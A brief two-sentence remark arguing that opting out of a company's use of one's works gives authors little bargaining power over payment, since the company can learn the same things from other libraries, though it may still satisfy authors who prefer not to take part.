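Opting out is a weak way to demand money, because a company can usually learn the same things from other libraries. It may still satisfy an author who doesn't want to take part.
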